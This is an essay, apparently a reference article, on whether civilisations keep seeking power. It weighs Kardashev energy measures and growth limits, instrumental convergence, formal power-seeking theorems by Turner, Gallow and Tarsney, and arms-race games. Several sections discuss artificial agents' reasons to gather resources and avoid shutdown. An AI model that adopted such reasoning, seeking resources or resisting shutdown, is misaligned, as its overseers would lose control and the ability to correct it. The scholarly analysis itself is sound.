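# Do Civilisations Keep Seeking Power, and Is Power Only a Means to Happiness?

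## What does it mean to say that a civilisation seeks power?

Much writing about the far future assumes that an advanced civilisation will go on gathering energy, technology and territory for as long as it can. Astronomers rely on this assumption when choosing which signs of alien technology to look for, and philosophers when estimating how large the human future could be. Other writers doubt it because they think power is worth having only for the welfare it brings, so people who already had enough power to live well would have little reason to gather more. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because they partly answer different questions.

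Power here means the capacity to bring about outcomes one chooses, through resources, technology or influence over others, as distinct from good fortune. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes a common intuition that an agent's power lies in its ability to play some causal part in producing outcomes. It quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who distinguished people who do well by exercising power from those who merely benefit from what others do. By that standard, a civilisation's ability to shade its planet from a violent star would count as power, whereas having an unusually calm star would be luck.

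A civilisation is not a single agent, so saying that it "seeks" power can mean different things. Its members may decide together to gain more power, or each may pursue private ends while the total rises as a by-product. The idea of a joint decision fits best where there is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government whose laws no state or army could defy. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper about the motives of artificial agents, considers the special case of one agent that has no serious rival and can set global policy alone. Humanity today is nowhere near being a singleton.

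### Power to do things and power over others

Political theorists distinguish "power to", such as a society's ability to prevent a disease by vaccinating all its children, from "power over", such as an empire's ability to make its neighbour pay tribute. Pansardi (2011), however, argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that power to do things also depends on social relations, so the two phrases describe aspects of one concept. Peter Morriss replied in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that human interdependence is a substantive fact about people and does not change the concept of power as an ability. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges their exchange inconclusive and proposes a position in between.

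For whole civilisations, the difference between power to do things and power over others is clearer in practice than in concept. Everyone can gain power to do things at once, as when a cheap new medicine spreads, but not power over each other. If two hostile states both double their armies, each can destroy more than before, but neither gains power over the other. A civilisation alone in its galaxy could have immense power to reshape matter with nobody outside it to dominate.

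### A trend, a reason and a contest

The claim that civilisations seek power can mean three things. It can mean that a civilisation's power has grown and will go on growing. It can mean that a civilisation has good reason to seek power whatever its goals, because energy and technology help with almost anything (Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis). Or it can mean that where societies compete, those that gather power outgrow or absorb the rest, so the societies that remain are the ones that seek power.

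The trend claim combines a record of past growth with a forecast, and only the record is secure. World energy use rose from about 5 trillion watts in 1965 to about 20 trillion in 2024. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) found that exponential growth of 2.0 per cent a year and a straight line both fit the data well, and his statistical comparison could not distinguish between them. Sixty years of data therefore cannot settle which to expect, although the two lead to very different forecasts. Energy use would match the output of the Sun in roughly 1,500 years on the exponential curve, but on the straight line it would take more than a thousand trillion years, about 100,000 times the age of the universe.

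Nikolai Kardashev, the Soviet astronomer who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by their energy use, assumed that this use would grow by 1 per cent a year and saw no reason to doubt that the growth would continue. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024) object that his projection is speculative because he did not tie it to any account of human needs. They constructed ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now. Energy use is still growing in four of them, but at close to Kardashev's rate in only one. The scenarios show that a stationary future is coherent, but not that it is likely. A companion paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere: Luminosity and Mass as Limits to Growth* (2024), notes that an earlier projection assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, in line with the data of its time, and that growth has since slowed to about 2 per cent.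 The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 per cent.

None of the three claims implies the others. A civilisation might have excellent reasons to want more power and still fail to get it because of war or a fuel shortage. Power might rise for centuries because of an arms race that every participant would rather end, in which case their goals would explain very little of the trend. A singleton has no rivals, so the argument from rivalry does not apply to it, but it may have many other reasons to seek power. The claims also call for different evidence. Energy statistics bear on the trend, while an argument about what a rational agent would do bears on reasons and could be sound even if no society had ever acted on it.

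*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), a preprint, merges the claims. It starts from a proposed physical law that nature favours the processes that use up available energy fastest, and concludes that ever-greater energy use is "not optional or cultural" for a long-lived technological society. It then projects that human energy use will match the sunlight reaching Earth around the year 2600 and the whole output of the Sun around 4100. These dates come from extending the present growth curve, as the preprint acknowledges, and not from the proposed law. Even if the physical tendency exists, it would not give anyone a reason to go along with it.

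### The view that power matters only for welfare

A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to obtain something else. An anaesthetic has instrumental value because it brings freedom from pain, which on most views has final value. Welfare is how well lives go for those who live them, and on one account it consists in happiness. Someone who spends a year in severe pain has lower welfare that year than she would have had in good health, however much money she earned. According to the contrasting view, power is like the anaesthetic, valuable as a means to welfare.

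The claim that power is only a means to happiness is about value, so one can accept it and still expect civilisations to gather power without end. Bostrom's argument treats resources as means throughout. A long history of growth would not refute the claim, just as a miser who hoards money all his life does not show that money is worth having for its own sake.

Anyone who wants to predict that the pursuit of power will slow or stop therefore has to add several premises:

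- The people who make the decisions care about welfare and act accordingly. A view about value can be true and widely ignored.
- At some reachable level, more power adds nothing to welfare, or too little to repay its cost. This is satiation. It is harder to defend for total welfare, the sum over everyone who exists, because further resources might support further people even when nobody alive could be made happier.
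- Gaining more power has a real cost in welfare.
- Rivals leave the civilisation free to stop.

The premise that gaining more power takes substantial effort may not hold for a civilisation that can build self-replicating probes, which nobody has yet done. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is an automatic spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. If every probe mined an asteroid and built two more, the fortieth generation of copies would number over a trillion, and the home civilisation would have built only the first probe. Bostrom argues that with such probes, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest distant resources, since it could use them to compute better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Even if these benefits diminished steeply, they could still justify the very small effort required.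 He grants that for agents without such probes, expansion may often not be worth the effort. So if a civilisation values power only as a means, whether it keeps seeking more depends on how much effort the next gain takes.

### Energy use as a measure of power

Testing any of this requires a way to measure a civilisation's power. The usual measure is energy use. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains that no one can measure or forecast how far a civilisation will go in art or government, whereas energy use is measurable and has risen for centuries. Energy use also makes physical sense as a measure, because every machine and living thing needs energy to do anything.

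Kardashev distinguished three types. The astronomer Carl Sagan later suggested rounder figures, so that the scale could take decimals.

| Type | Energy at the civilisation's command | Kardashev's figure (watts) | Sagan's figure (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A planet's (for Kardashev, what humanity used in 1964) | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| II | A star's | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| III | A galaxy's | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ |

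Later writers turned Sagan's steps into a formula that now goes by his name:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the civilisation's power in the physicist's sense, the energy it uses per second, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and then dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73. Differences between estimates of energy use hardly affect K, because each whole step on the scale multiplies energy use by ten billion. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports an IEA total of 655. Both totals give 0.73. Humanity has moved from about 0.58 in 1800 to 0.73 now, and it would have to use 500 times as much energy as today to reach 1.0.

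Above all, the measure leaves out efficiency. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years and the world economy 14-fold, so a unit of energy now supports more than twice the output it once did. K does not reflect that gain. The same review includes an estimate that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that burning fossil fuels loses about the same fraction of their energy. If engineers could eliminate all the waste while everyone kept the same light, warmth and transport, humanity's K would fall from 0.73 to 0.68, even though people could still do everything they do now.

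Gurovich also objects that Kardashev's scale gives the same score to a civilisation that wastes its energy and one that computes with it. Ćirković, an astronomer who expects advanced civilisations to optimise more than they expand, calls the scale partially misleading in *Against the Empire* (2008). Kardashev could have included efficiency, since the anthropologist Leslie White had proposed in 1943 that culture develops as people harness more energy per head *or* use it more efficiently. Kardashev's scale measures only total energy, so a billion poor people and a million rich ones can score the same. It also doesn't measure power over others.

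A civilisation's energy use is also a poor guide to its territory. *Luminosity and Mass as Limits to Growth* points out that users of the Kardashev scale tend to assume that energy use and territory grow together, although neither kind of growth requires the other. In one of the ten scenarios, people draw on resources from Mercury to the outer edge of the Sun's influence while using only about three times as much energy as today. The paper therefore treats Kardashev's types as upper limits on the starlight available within a given region, which don't predict whether anyone will approach them.

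### Seeking power for ever and growing exponentially for ever

A civilisation seeks power for ever if it always takes more when it can. This describes a policy and doesn't specify how fast the civilisation's power grows. Exponential growth, in which power rises by the same percentage every year, is a far stronger claim, and physics rules it out in the long run.

The time exponential growth takes to reach a ceiling is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the present level, divided by the growth rate. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 1.9 × 10¹³ times what humanity uses. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 30.6, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reaches the same coefficient. At 1 per cent a year, energy use would therefore match the Sun's output in about 3,100 years, and at 2 per cent it would take half as long. Even a large error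 in the starting figure makes little difference. If humanity used twice as much energy today, growth at 1 per cent would reach the Sun's output only 69 years sooner.

Trouble would start much earlier on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would make the planet uninhabitable in about a thousand years. A civilisation growing at that rate would have to move most of its energy use into space by then, or slow down.

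A civilisation can draw on stars beyond the Sun, but the speed of light limits how fast it can reach them. Nachtrieb and Smith picture a civilisation that uses all the starlight inside an expanding sphere. If stars are evenly spread, its energy supply rises with the cube of the radius R, so for the supply to grow at a rate r, the edge must move outward at a speed of rR/3, which increases as the sphere grows. At 1 per cent a year, the edge reaches the speed of light when the radius is 300 light-years, some 4,360 years from now. The civilisation would then use roughly 440,000 times the output of the Sun, and it could not sustain 1 per cent growth for another year.

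From that point, even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, at most in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. Doubling a sphere's volume means increasing its radius by 26 per cent, which at light speed takes about 80 years from a radius of 300 light-years and about 80,000 years from 300,000. Bostrom adds that real growth would be uneven, since stars lie in a flat disc and galaxies in clusters. Growth would finally fall to zero, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of range. The galaxies that a civilisation starting now could ever reach make up its reachable universe, which is vast but finite.

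Better efficiency only delays these limits. Recovering all the energy now wasted would triple the useful supply, enough for 110 years of growth at 1 per cent a year. Doing more with each useful joule could allow much more growth than that, though how much is an open question.

Slower growth does not by itself give an agent a reason to stop acquiring resources, even if the agent discounts the future exponentially and its resources grow only polynomially. Bostrom argues that the same discount applies to the resources a probe will collect and to those needed to launch it. If the launch is a hundred million years away, both are worth almost nothing to the agent today. The agent therefore only needs to compare what the next probe will bring in with what it will use, both valued at about the time of launch. That comparison can keep favouring another launch long after growth has become very slow.

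## Why would a civilisation with almost any goal want more power?

Suppose one civilisation wants above all to make music and another to prove theorems. Both need energy, both would benefit from better machines, and neither can pursue its goal if an asteroid destroys it. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like this. As Bostrom stated it in 2012, some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

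The idea is slightly older than the name. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that would be present unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom shares the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that people need willpower to resist. Most people who file a tax return, for example, do so because not filing would get in the way of much else that they want, not because they feel an urge to file.

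Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about artificial agents, but their reasoning does not depend on what an agent is made of. It does require the agent to have goals and plan how to achieve them, so applying it to a civilisation means treating the civilisation as a single decision-maker. This is easiest to justify for a singleton.

Bostrom lists five things that nearly any agent would have reason to want: survival, the preservation of its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Preserving goals is on the list because a civilisation that stops caring about music, for example, will probably make less of it. Philosophers dispute this item, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The debate about civilisations mostly concerns technology and resources.

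### Why a singleton would seek technology and resources

Better technology, for Bostrom, means a more efficient way of turning inputs into something the agent values, so whether a machine counts as an improvement depends on whose values one uses. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient. But the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, may have had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world as it wished, probably including spacecraft for settling other solar systems. He also gives five reasons why it might forgo a technology:

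- It foresees no use for the technology.
- Development would cost more than the technology is worth to it, perhaps because it cares little about the distant future.
- One of its final values forbids the technology. A civilisation might, for example, regard altering its members' minds as wrong in itself.
- It is not sure that it will stay united. A world government might avoid developing weapons that would help rebels or make its own collapse more destructive.
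- It has committed itself not to develop the technology, and the commitment still binds it after becoming inconvenient.

Bostrom thinks the argument about technology extends to resources, even for an agent with no society around it. People gather far more than they need to live, often for status or influence. Without those motives, an agent might be expected to stop at some modest level, but mature technology could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it values, including computers, new lives and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

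Expansion would also take less effort, since an agent with self-replicating probes only has to build the first successful one. Bostrom therefore expects even an agent that cares only about its home planet to harvest distant matter, whether or not it discounts the future. A civilisation that only wanted to keep its own planet habitable could use the matter to build shields against comets and computers that model the climate. Bostrom acknowledges that a civilisation that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how the possible presence of other powerful agents would change these reasons.

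Even a goal that looks easy to satisfy may not end the pursuit of power. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps testing and acquires more resources for further tests. Each test adds less to its confidence than the one before. But an agent that always maximises expected utility will go on testing if doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action has higher expected utility.

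The example only works for an agent that strictly maximises a single goal. An agent that was content to be 99.9999 per cent sure would stop testing. So would one that also valued leisure, once it preferred more leisure to the certainty another test would add. Actual societies have many goals, so another test would nearly always take time or resources from some of the others.

### When declining returns make stopping rational

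How far a civilisation should go therefore depends on what the next gain costs. Suppose that its benefit from resources R is

B(R) = 1 − 1/R

where R = 1 is its starting stock and a benefit of 1 is the most that any amount of resources could bring. Ten units give a benefit of 0.9, and a million give 0.999999. Doubling the stock from R to 2R adds

1/R − 1/(2R) = 1/(2R)

At R = 1,000,000 the gain is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the doubling also causes a loss of 10⁻⁶ in the same units, the loss is twice the gain and stopping is rational. This loss is very small, about equal to the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of falling back to a benefit of zero. If every doubling caused the same loss, a civilisation that began with one unit should double its stock 19 times and stop at about 524,000 units.

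Needing only a one-off sacrifice changes the answer less than one might expect. Suppose a sacrifice of 10⁻⁶ produces a self-replicating probe that provides all later growth. At R = 1,000,000, everything still to be gained is worth 1/R, or 10⁻⁶, so the probe would break even only if it eventually brought in infinite resources. When benefits have a ceiling and the civilisation is already close to it, later growth cannot make up for too large a first sacrifice, even if no more sacrifices are needed.

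How costs change with size matters more. If each doubling costs 1/(4R), the cost is always half the gain and the civilisation should never stop. If the cost falls more slowly than the gain, for instance in proportion to 1/√R, the civilisation should stop at some size. Bostrom thinks a civilisation might keep acquiring resources indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns, because he expects the cost of acquiring them to keep declining.

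Whether expansion is worthwhile also depends on what it uses up or harms. If it uses up only resources and brings back more than it uses, the civilisation ends with a larger R and so a larger benefit, however rich it was before (leaving aside any loss from waiting), so declining returns alone never justify stopping. Stopping can be justified if expansion also involves danger, unpleasant work, the loss of places that people wanted to leave alone, or harm to something else the civilisation cares about. A civilisation that values untouched planets for their own sake loses something with each planet it mines, and if it already has a million units of resources, the extra ore would do little to compensate.

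This reasoning assumes that the benefit from resources has a ceiling. If the goal is total welfare, and each new planet could support as many happy people as the last, doubling the resources doubles the benefit, however large the stock already is. The formula also leaves out security. At R = 1,000,000, if doubling the stock made possible defences that removed a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, the total gain would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, enough to make the doubling worthwhile.

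### Do most possible goals favour keeping options open?

Bostrom argues from examples, so readers might suspect that he picked goals for which power happens to be useful. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed this by asking what would be best for most of the goals an agent could have.

Suppose a civilisation can either stay on its home planet for good (outcome A) or build ships, which would let it choose later between a network of colonies (outcome B) and a fleet that never settles (outcome C). There are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst. A comes first in two of them, and B or C comes first in the other four. If each ranking is equally likely, the probability that building ships best serves the civilisation's goal is 2/3. If the ships kept 99 outcomes open instead of two, the probability would be 99/100.

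The calculation assumes that the civilisation has no ties at the top of its ranking, cares only about the final outcome and not how it got there, loses nothing by building ships, and will later choose the better of B and C. Most importantly, it assumes that the distribution of goals is symmetric, which means that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. If history had left nearly everyone deeply attached to the home planet, the distribution would not be symmetric and the probability of staying could be close to 1.

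The full model is a Markov decision process, a standard tool for studying choices over time. There is a finite set of states, the agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state gives it some reward. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

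V* is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent can obtain starting from s, and E is the average over possible goals. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and subtracting it leaves only the rewards that come later. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. (This average reward matches the probability in the ships example only by coincidence.) This definition is close to the ordinary sense of power, the ability to bring about outcomes one chooses.

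The theorem about choices compares two actions, each leading to a region that the agent cannot reach in any other way. It applies when the options in one region include a relabelled copy of the options in the other. In the small case, the ships offer outcomes B and C, and B alone is a relabelled copy of outcome A. The theorem does not require independent rewards or a uniform distribution of goals. Any belief about the agent's goal can be turned into other versions by swapping rewards among states, and at least as many of these versions favour the action with more options as favour the other.

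"At least half" is a weak guarantee. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises it to at least three-quarters in a toy example and proves that the tendency to seek power is stronger in environments with more symmetries. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results depend heavily on how one divides the future into outcomes. Turner and colleagues represent an agent's shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere, so most goals favour avoiding it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. The ships example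 has the same weakness. If outcome A is split into three outcomes that differ only in the planet's official anthem, staying at home wins with probability 3/5.

The natural reply is that any sensible agent would value three nearly identical outcomes about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that accepting it means giving up the counting that the original conclusion relied on, because we would first need to know which differences between outcomes the agent cares about. We can't learn that from the mathematics, even though it is sound.

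### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires might be random, but still doubts that it would seek power. He distinguishes between power being useful to have and being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, for example, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

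Some people have told him that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs. He answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to treat as unknown. This seems only partly right, because how much metal and energy a probe uses depends on engineering, whatever the agent wants. His answer is much stronger for costs such as danger or the loss of something the agent loves.

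Gallow models the desires directly in an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, by assigning a random value to every complete way the world could go. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that the probabilities are symmetric around that value, and that learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. He proves that, for any two courses of action, desires drawn in this way are equally likely to favour either. They are therefore no more likely to favour a plan that includes gathering resources than any single alternative.

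He does find that an agent with random desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others. It slightly favours choices that leave less to chance. In an illustration with three options, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In many simple decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. And it tends to favour choices that allow more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait and choose one of 99 others instead, today's prize is the best in just one case out of 100, so it will almost always wait.

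But having more choices later is not the same as being safe or powerful. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. On his assumptions, an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many more choices. The preference for predictability might even lead an agent to avoid new technology, because its effects are hard to foresee.

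A commenter on the draft objected that the model leaves out actions that put the agent in a better position later, which are the whole point of the thesis. Any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but someone who holds 99 of the 100 tickets will probably win. Similarly, two particular plans may be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all the best plans begin with improving technology. Gallow replied that his results hold for every decision, including those where an action can improve the agent's later position. He added that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

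The commenter then proposed a case with neither effect. In this case, the world is completely predictable, and improving technology does not change the number of actions available at each step, but only makes each later action change the world ten times as much. The commenter expected that improving technology first would be better for most goals.

Whether they would depends on an unstated assumption in the exchange. If the value of each complete history is independent of the others, as in Gallow's model, technology has no advantage in this case, because it gives the agent no additional plans and every plan is equally likely to be the best. If similar histories have similar values, technology has a large advantage, because bigger changes let the agent get closer to what it wants in the time it has. Other commenters objected that independence is unrealistic, and they seem right. Someone who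 would love a world of ten billion happy people would hardly be indifferent to a world with one person fewer. Assuming that similar outcomes have similar values makes a simple count of outcomes less convincing but strengthens the case for tools and energy.

### Can options be ranked by power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the thesis that needs weaker assumptions about goals. His agent moves through a finite decision tree. At each position it can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. A position with a wider range of lotteries gives the agent more power. The agent's goal is drawn at random from a symmetric distribution that gives every range of possible goals a nonzero probability and makes the agent almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. The values of different outcomes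 need not be independent.

He proves a result for each of four ways in which one position can offer more than another:

| What the stronger position offers | How an agent with a random goal chooses between them |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others too | More likely to choose the stronger, but not certain to |
| An extension of the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose the stronger |
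| The same lotteries and others too, but only after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger |
| An extension in every direction, but only after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose the stronger, but not certain to |

A stronger position extends a weaker one "in every direction" if, for any lottery the weaker one offers, the stronger one lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An all-purpose resource such as energy or money comes close to this, although Tarsney admits that this claim involves quite a bit of idealisation. An agent would accept some small risk to gain power of this kind, so the result also applies when power isn't free. Survival fits the first row if a living agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would happen after its death. Free information fits it too, since an agent can always ignore what it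 learns.

Gallow remarked that some definitions of "power" make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but thinks they are informative as idealisations. The bigger limitation is that the results rarely apply exactly. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position offers everything the other does.

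Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of positions can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A case with four possible outcomes shows why. Suppose a civilisation can build either a shield or an engine. The shield lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The engine lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

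If the civilisation is easy to please, so that three outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the shield gives it an expected value of 1 and the engine 5/6. If it is hard to please, so that one outcome is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, the shield gives it 1/3 and the engine 1/2. If we know only that the distribution over its goals is symmetric, we cannot say which device it will probably build. Still, either civilisation would do better with either device than with neither, since four equally likely outcomes would give the first 3/4 and the second 1/4. A people content with most futures may therefore still want power, but mainly the power to prevent disasters, which need not involve expansion.

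Tarsney makes an important exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects are already very good or pursuing the power would require great sacrifices. In a world with many powerful agents, he thinks the thesis may predict little, because seeking power there is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life. Among possible civilisations, a singleton with self-replicating probes comes closest to fitting the exception.

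Some agents might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney accepts that, because of this possibility, we can't be certain an agent will choose more power. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents could still tend to seek power.

### From useful power to power without limit

Thorstad mainly criticises what people infer from the thesis. He distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that certain things, including power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest, which he rejects as unproven, is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would mean permanent catastrophe for humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could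 get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point with nation-states. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, because it may also care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Thorstad adds that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek power in that sense.

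Thorstad is concerned with artificial agents and human extinction, but predictions about civilisations have the same gap. To predict that a civilisation will take more power whenever it can, we must assume that its wish for more will outweigh everything else it cares about, at every stage and no matter what it must give up for the next gain. Bostrom's definition does not support this assumption, because it requires only that something would increase the chances of success, however slightly. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* likewise argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal.

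The theorems also don't show which possible goals an agent is likely to have. Thorstad considers someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible goal that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to his options gives more possible goals that favour crime. None of this makes him more likely to rob her, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning rather than drawn at random.

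A civilisation's goals also have causes. Bostrom himself thinks that aliens, unlike artificial minds, would probably have motives typical of evolved creatures, such as concern about food, injury and offspring. Such motives could make a civilisation keener to expand than a random goal would, or more attached to its home, and we cannot work out which by counting possible goals.

Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, observes that their arguments mainly show too little support for the strong thesis, without showing that it is false. He also notes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be enough to justify worrying about it. That is a fair reply about risk, but it does not help predict what civilisations will usually do.

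The defensible version of the thesis is that a civilisation with almost any goal has reason to take more power if doing so opens up options without closing off any that it values, and if the gain is worth the resources used and little else is lost. These conditions might hold for a very long time for a singleton that could build self-replicating probes, so the thesis supports the expectation that such a civilisation would expand. If gaining power would involve danger, hard work or the loss of things a civilisation loves, the thesis doesn't settle whether it would expand, and it could have good reasons to stop.

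## Does rivalry force societies to gather power whether or not they want it?

The members of a civilisation want different things, and even a fair vote among them may not produce anything like a common goal.

Suppose three equally large factions have to choose between expanding into space, consuming more at home and preserving the home planet as it is.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Reason for the second choice |
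|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Expansion | Consumption | Preservation | Better to use resources than leave them idle |
| Consumers | Consumption | Preservation | Expansion | Spacecraft cost more than anything else |
| Preservers | Preservation | Expansion | Consumption | Better to mine asteroids than the home planet |

Settlers and preservers both prefer expansion to consumption, so expansion beats consumption by two factions to one. Settlers and consumers both prefer consumption to preservation, so consumption beats preservation by the same margin. But preservation beats expansion, because consumers and preservers both prefer it. Each faction's ranking is consistent, yet a majority would prefer another option to whatever the civilisation chooses. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

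If the civilisation votes on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on who sets the order. If it reopened the question every decade, it could build a fleet, scrap it to protect the home planet, open mines there and then go back to building ships.

Cycles are not inevitable. If the preservers ranked consumption above expansion, consumption would beat both alternatives. A constitution or a dictator could also settle the matter, whatever the rankings. But even a singleton might have no consistent goal if it decided everything by majority vote, and then the instrumental convergence thesis would not apply to it.

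Rivalry could make a civilisation gather power regardless of what its members want, because it can give each of them a reason to seek power that depends on what the others might do.

### How two peaceful states can end up in an arms race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each show restraint or build weapons. The numbers below measure the welfare of each state's people, with A's first, so neither state values weapons for their own sake.

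| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and each get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had built.

The answer can change if the states face this choice every year. Suppose they value next year's welfare at a fraction d of this year's, and each promises to hold back until the other builds, then to build every year after that. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − d). A state that breaks it gets 4 this year and 2 every year after, worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if d is 1/2 or more. States that care moderately about the future can therefore hold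 back with no authority above them, as long as each would notice if the other cheated and a year's head start wouldn't let the cheater destroy the other.

In this game, each state would exploit a defenceless neighbour, but fear alone can be enough to make states arm. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. What one state builds to protect itself can look to its neighbour like preparation for an attack, so the neighbour arms as well, and both may end up less safe. Lowering the payoff for building alone from 4 to 2.5 gives a game in which each state would rather hold back if the other did. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A, and building is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is better only if p is above 0.8, so a state that was 75 per cent sure of its neighbour's restraint would still build.

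The political scientist John Mearsheimer believes that rivalry normally forces states to pursue power. As Jebari and Adler (2025) summarise his view in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, each state does so to survive, because no central authority protects it from the others. Their example of how far this can go is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Because weapons require factories, energy and engineers, an arms race can increase a civilisation's total power while making its members worse off.

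### Competition as a driver of technology

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, the theory that military and economic competition largely determines the direction of technology in the long run. Engineers, governments and customers can strongly influence what becomes of an invention over a few years. Over centuries, however, a society that turns down an advantageous technology risks losing out to societies that use it. A kingdom whose nobles dislike railways can do without them for a while, but probably not once its neighbours can move an army to the border in two days.

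The theory can hold even if nobody wants the overall result, but only if competition is severe enough that a society suffers when it falls behind. It therefore predicts much weaker pressure on a remote island than on a small state between two empires.

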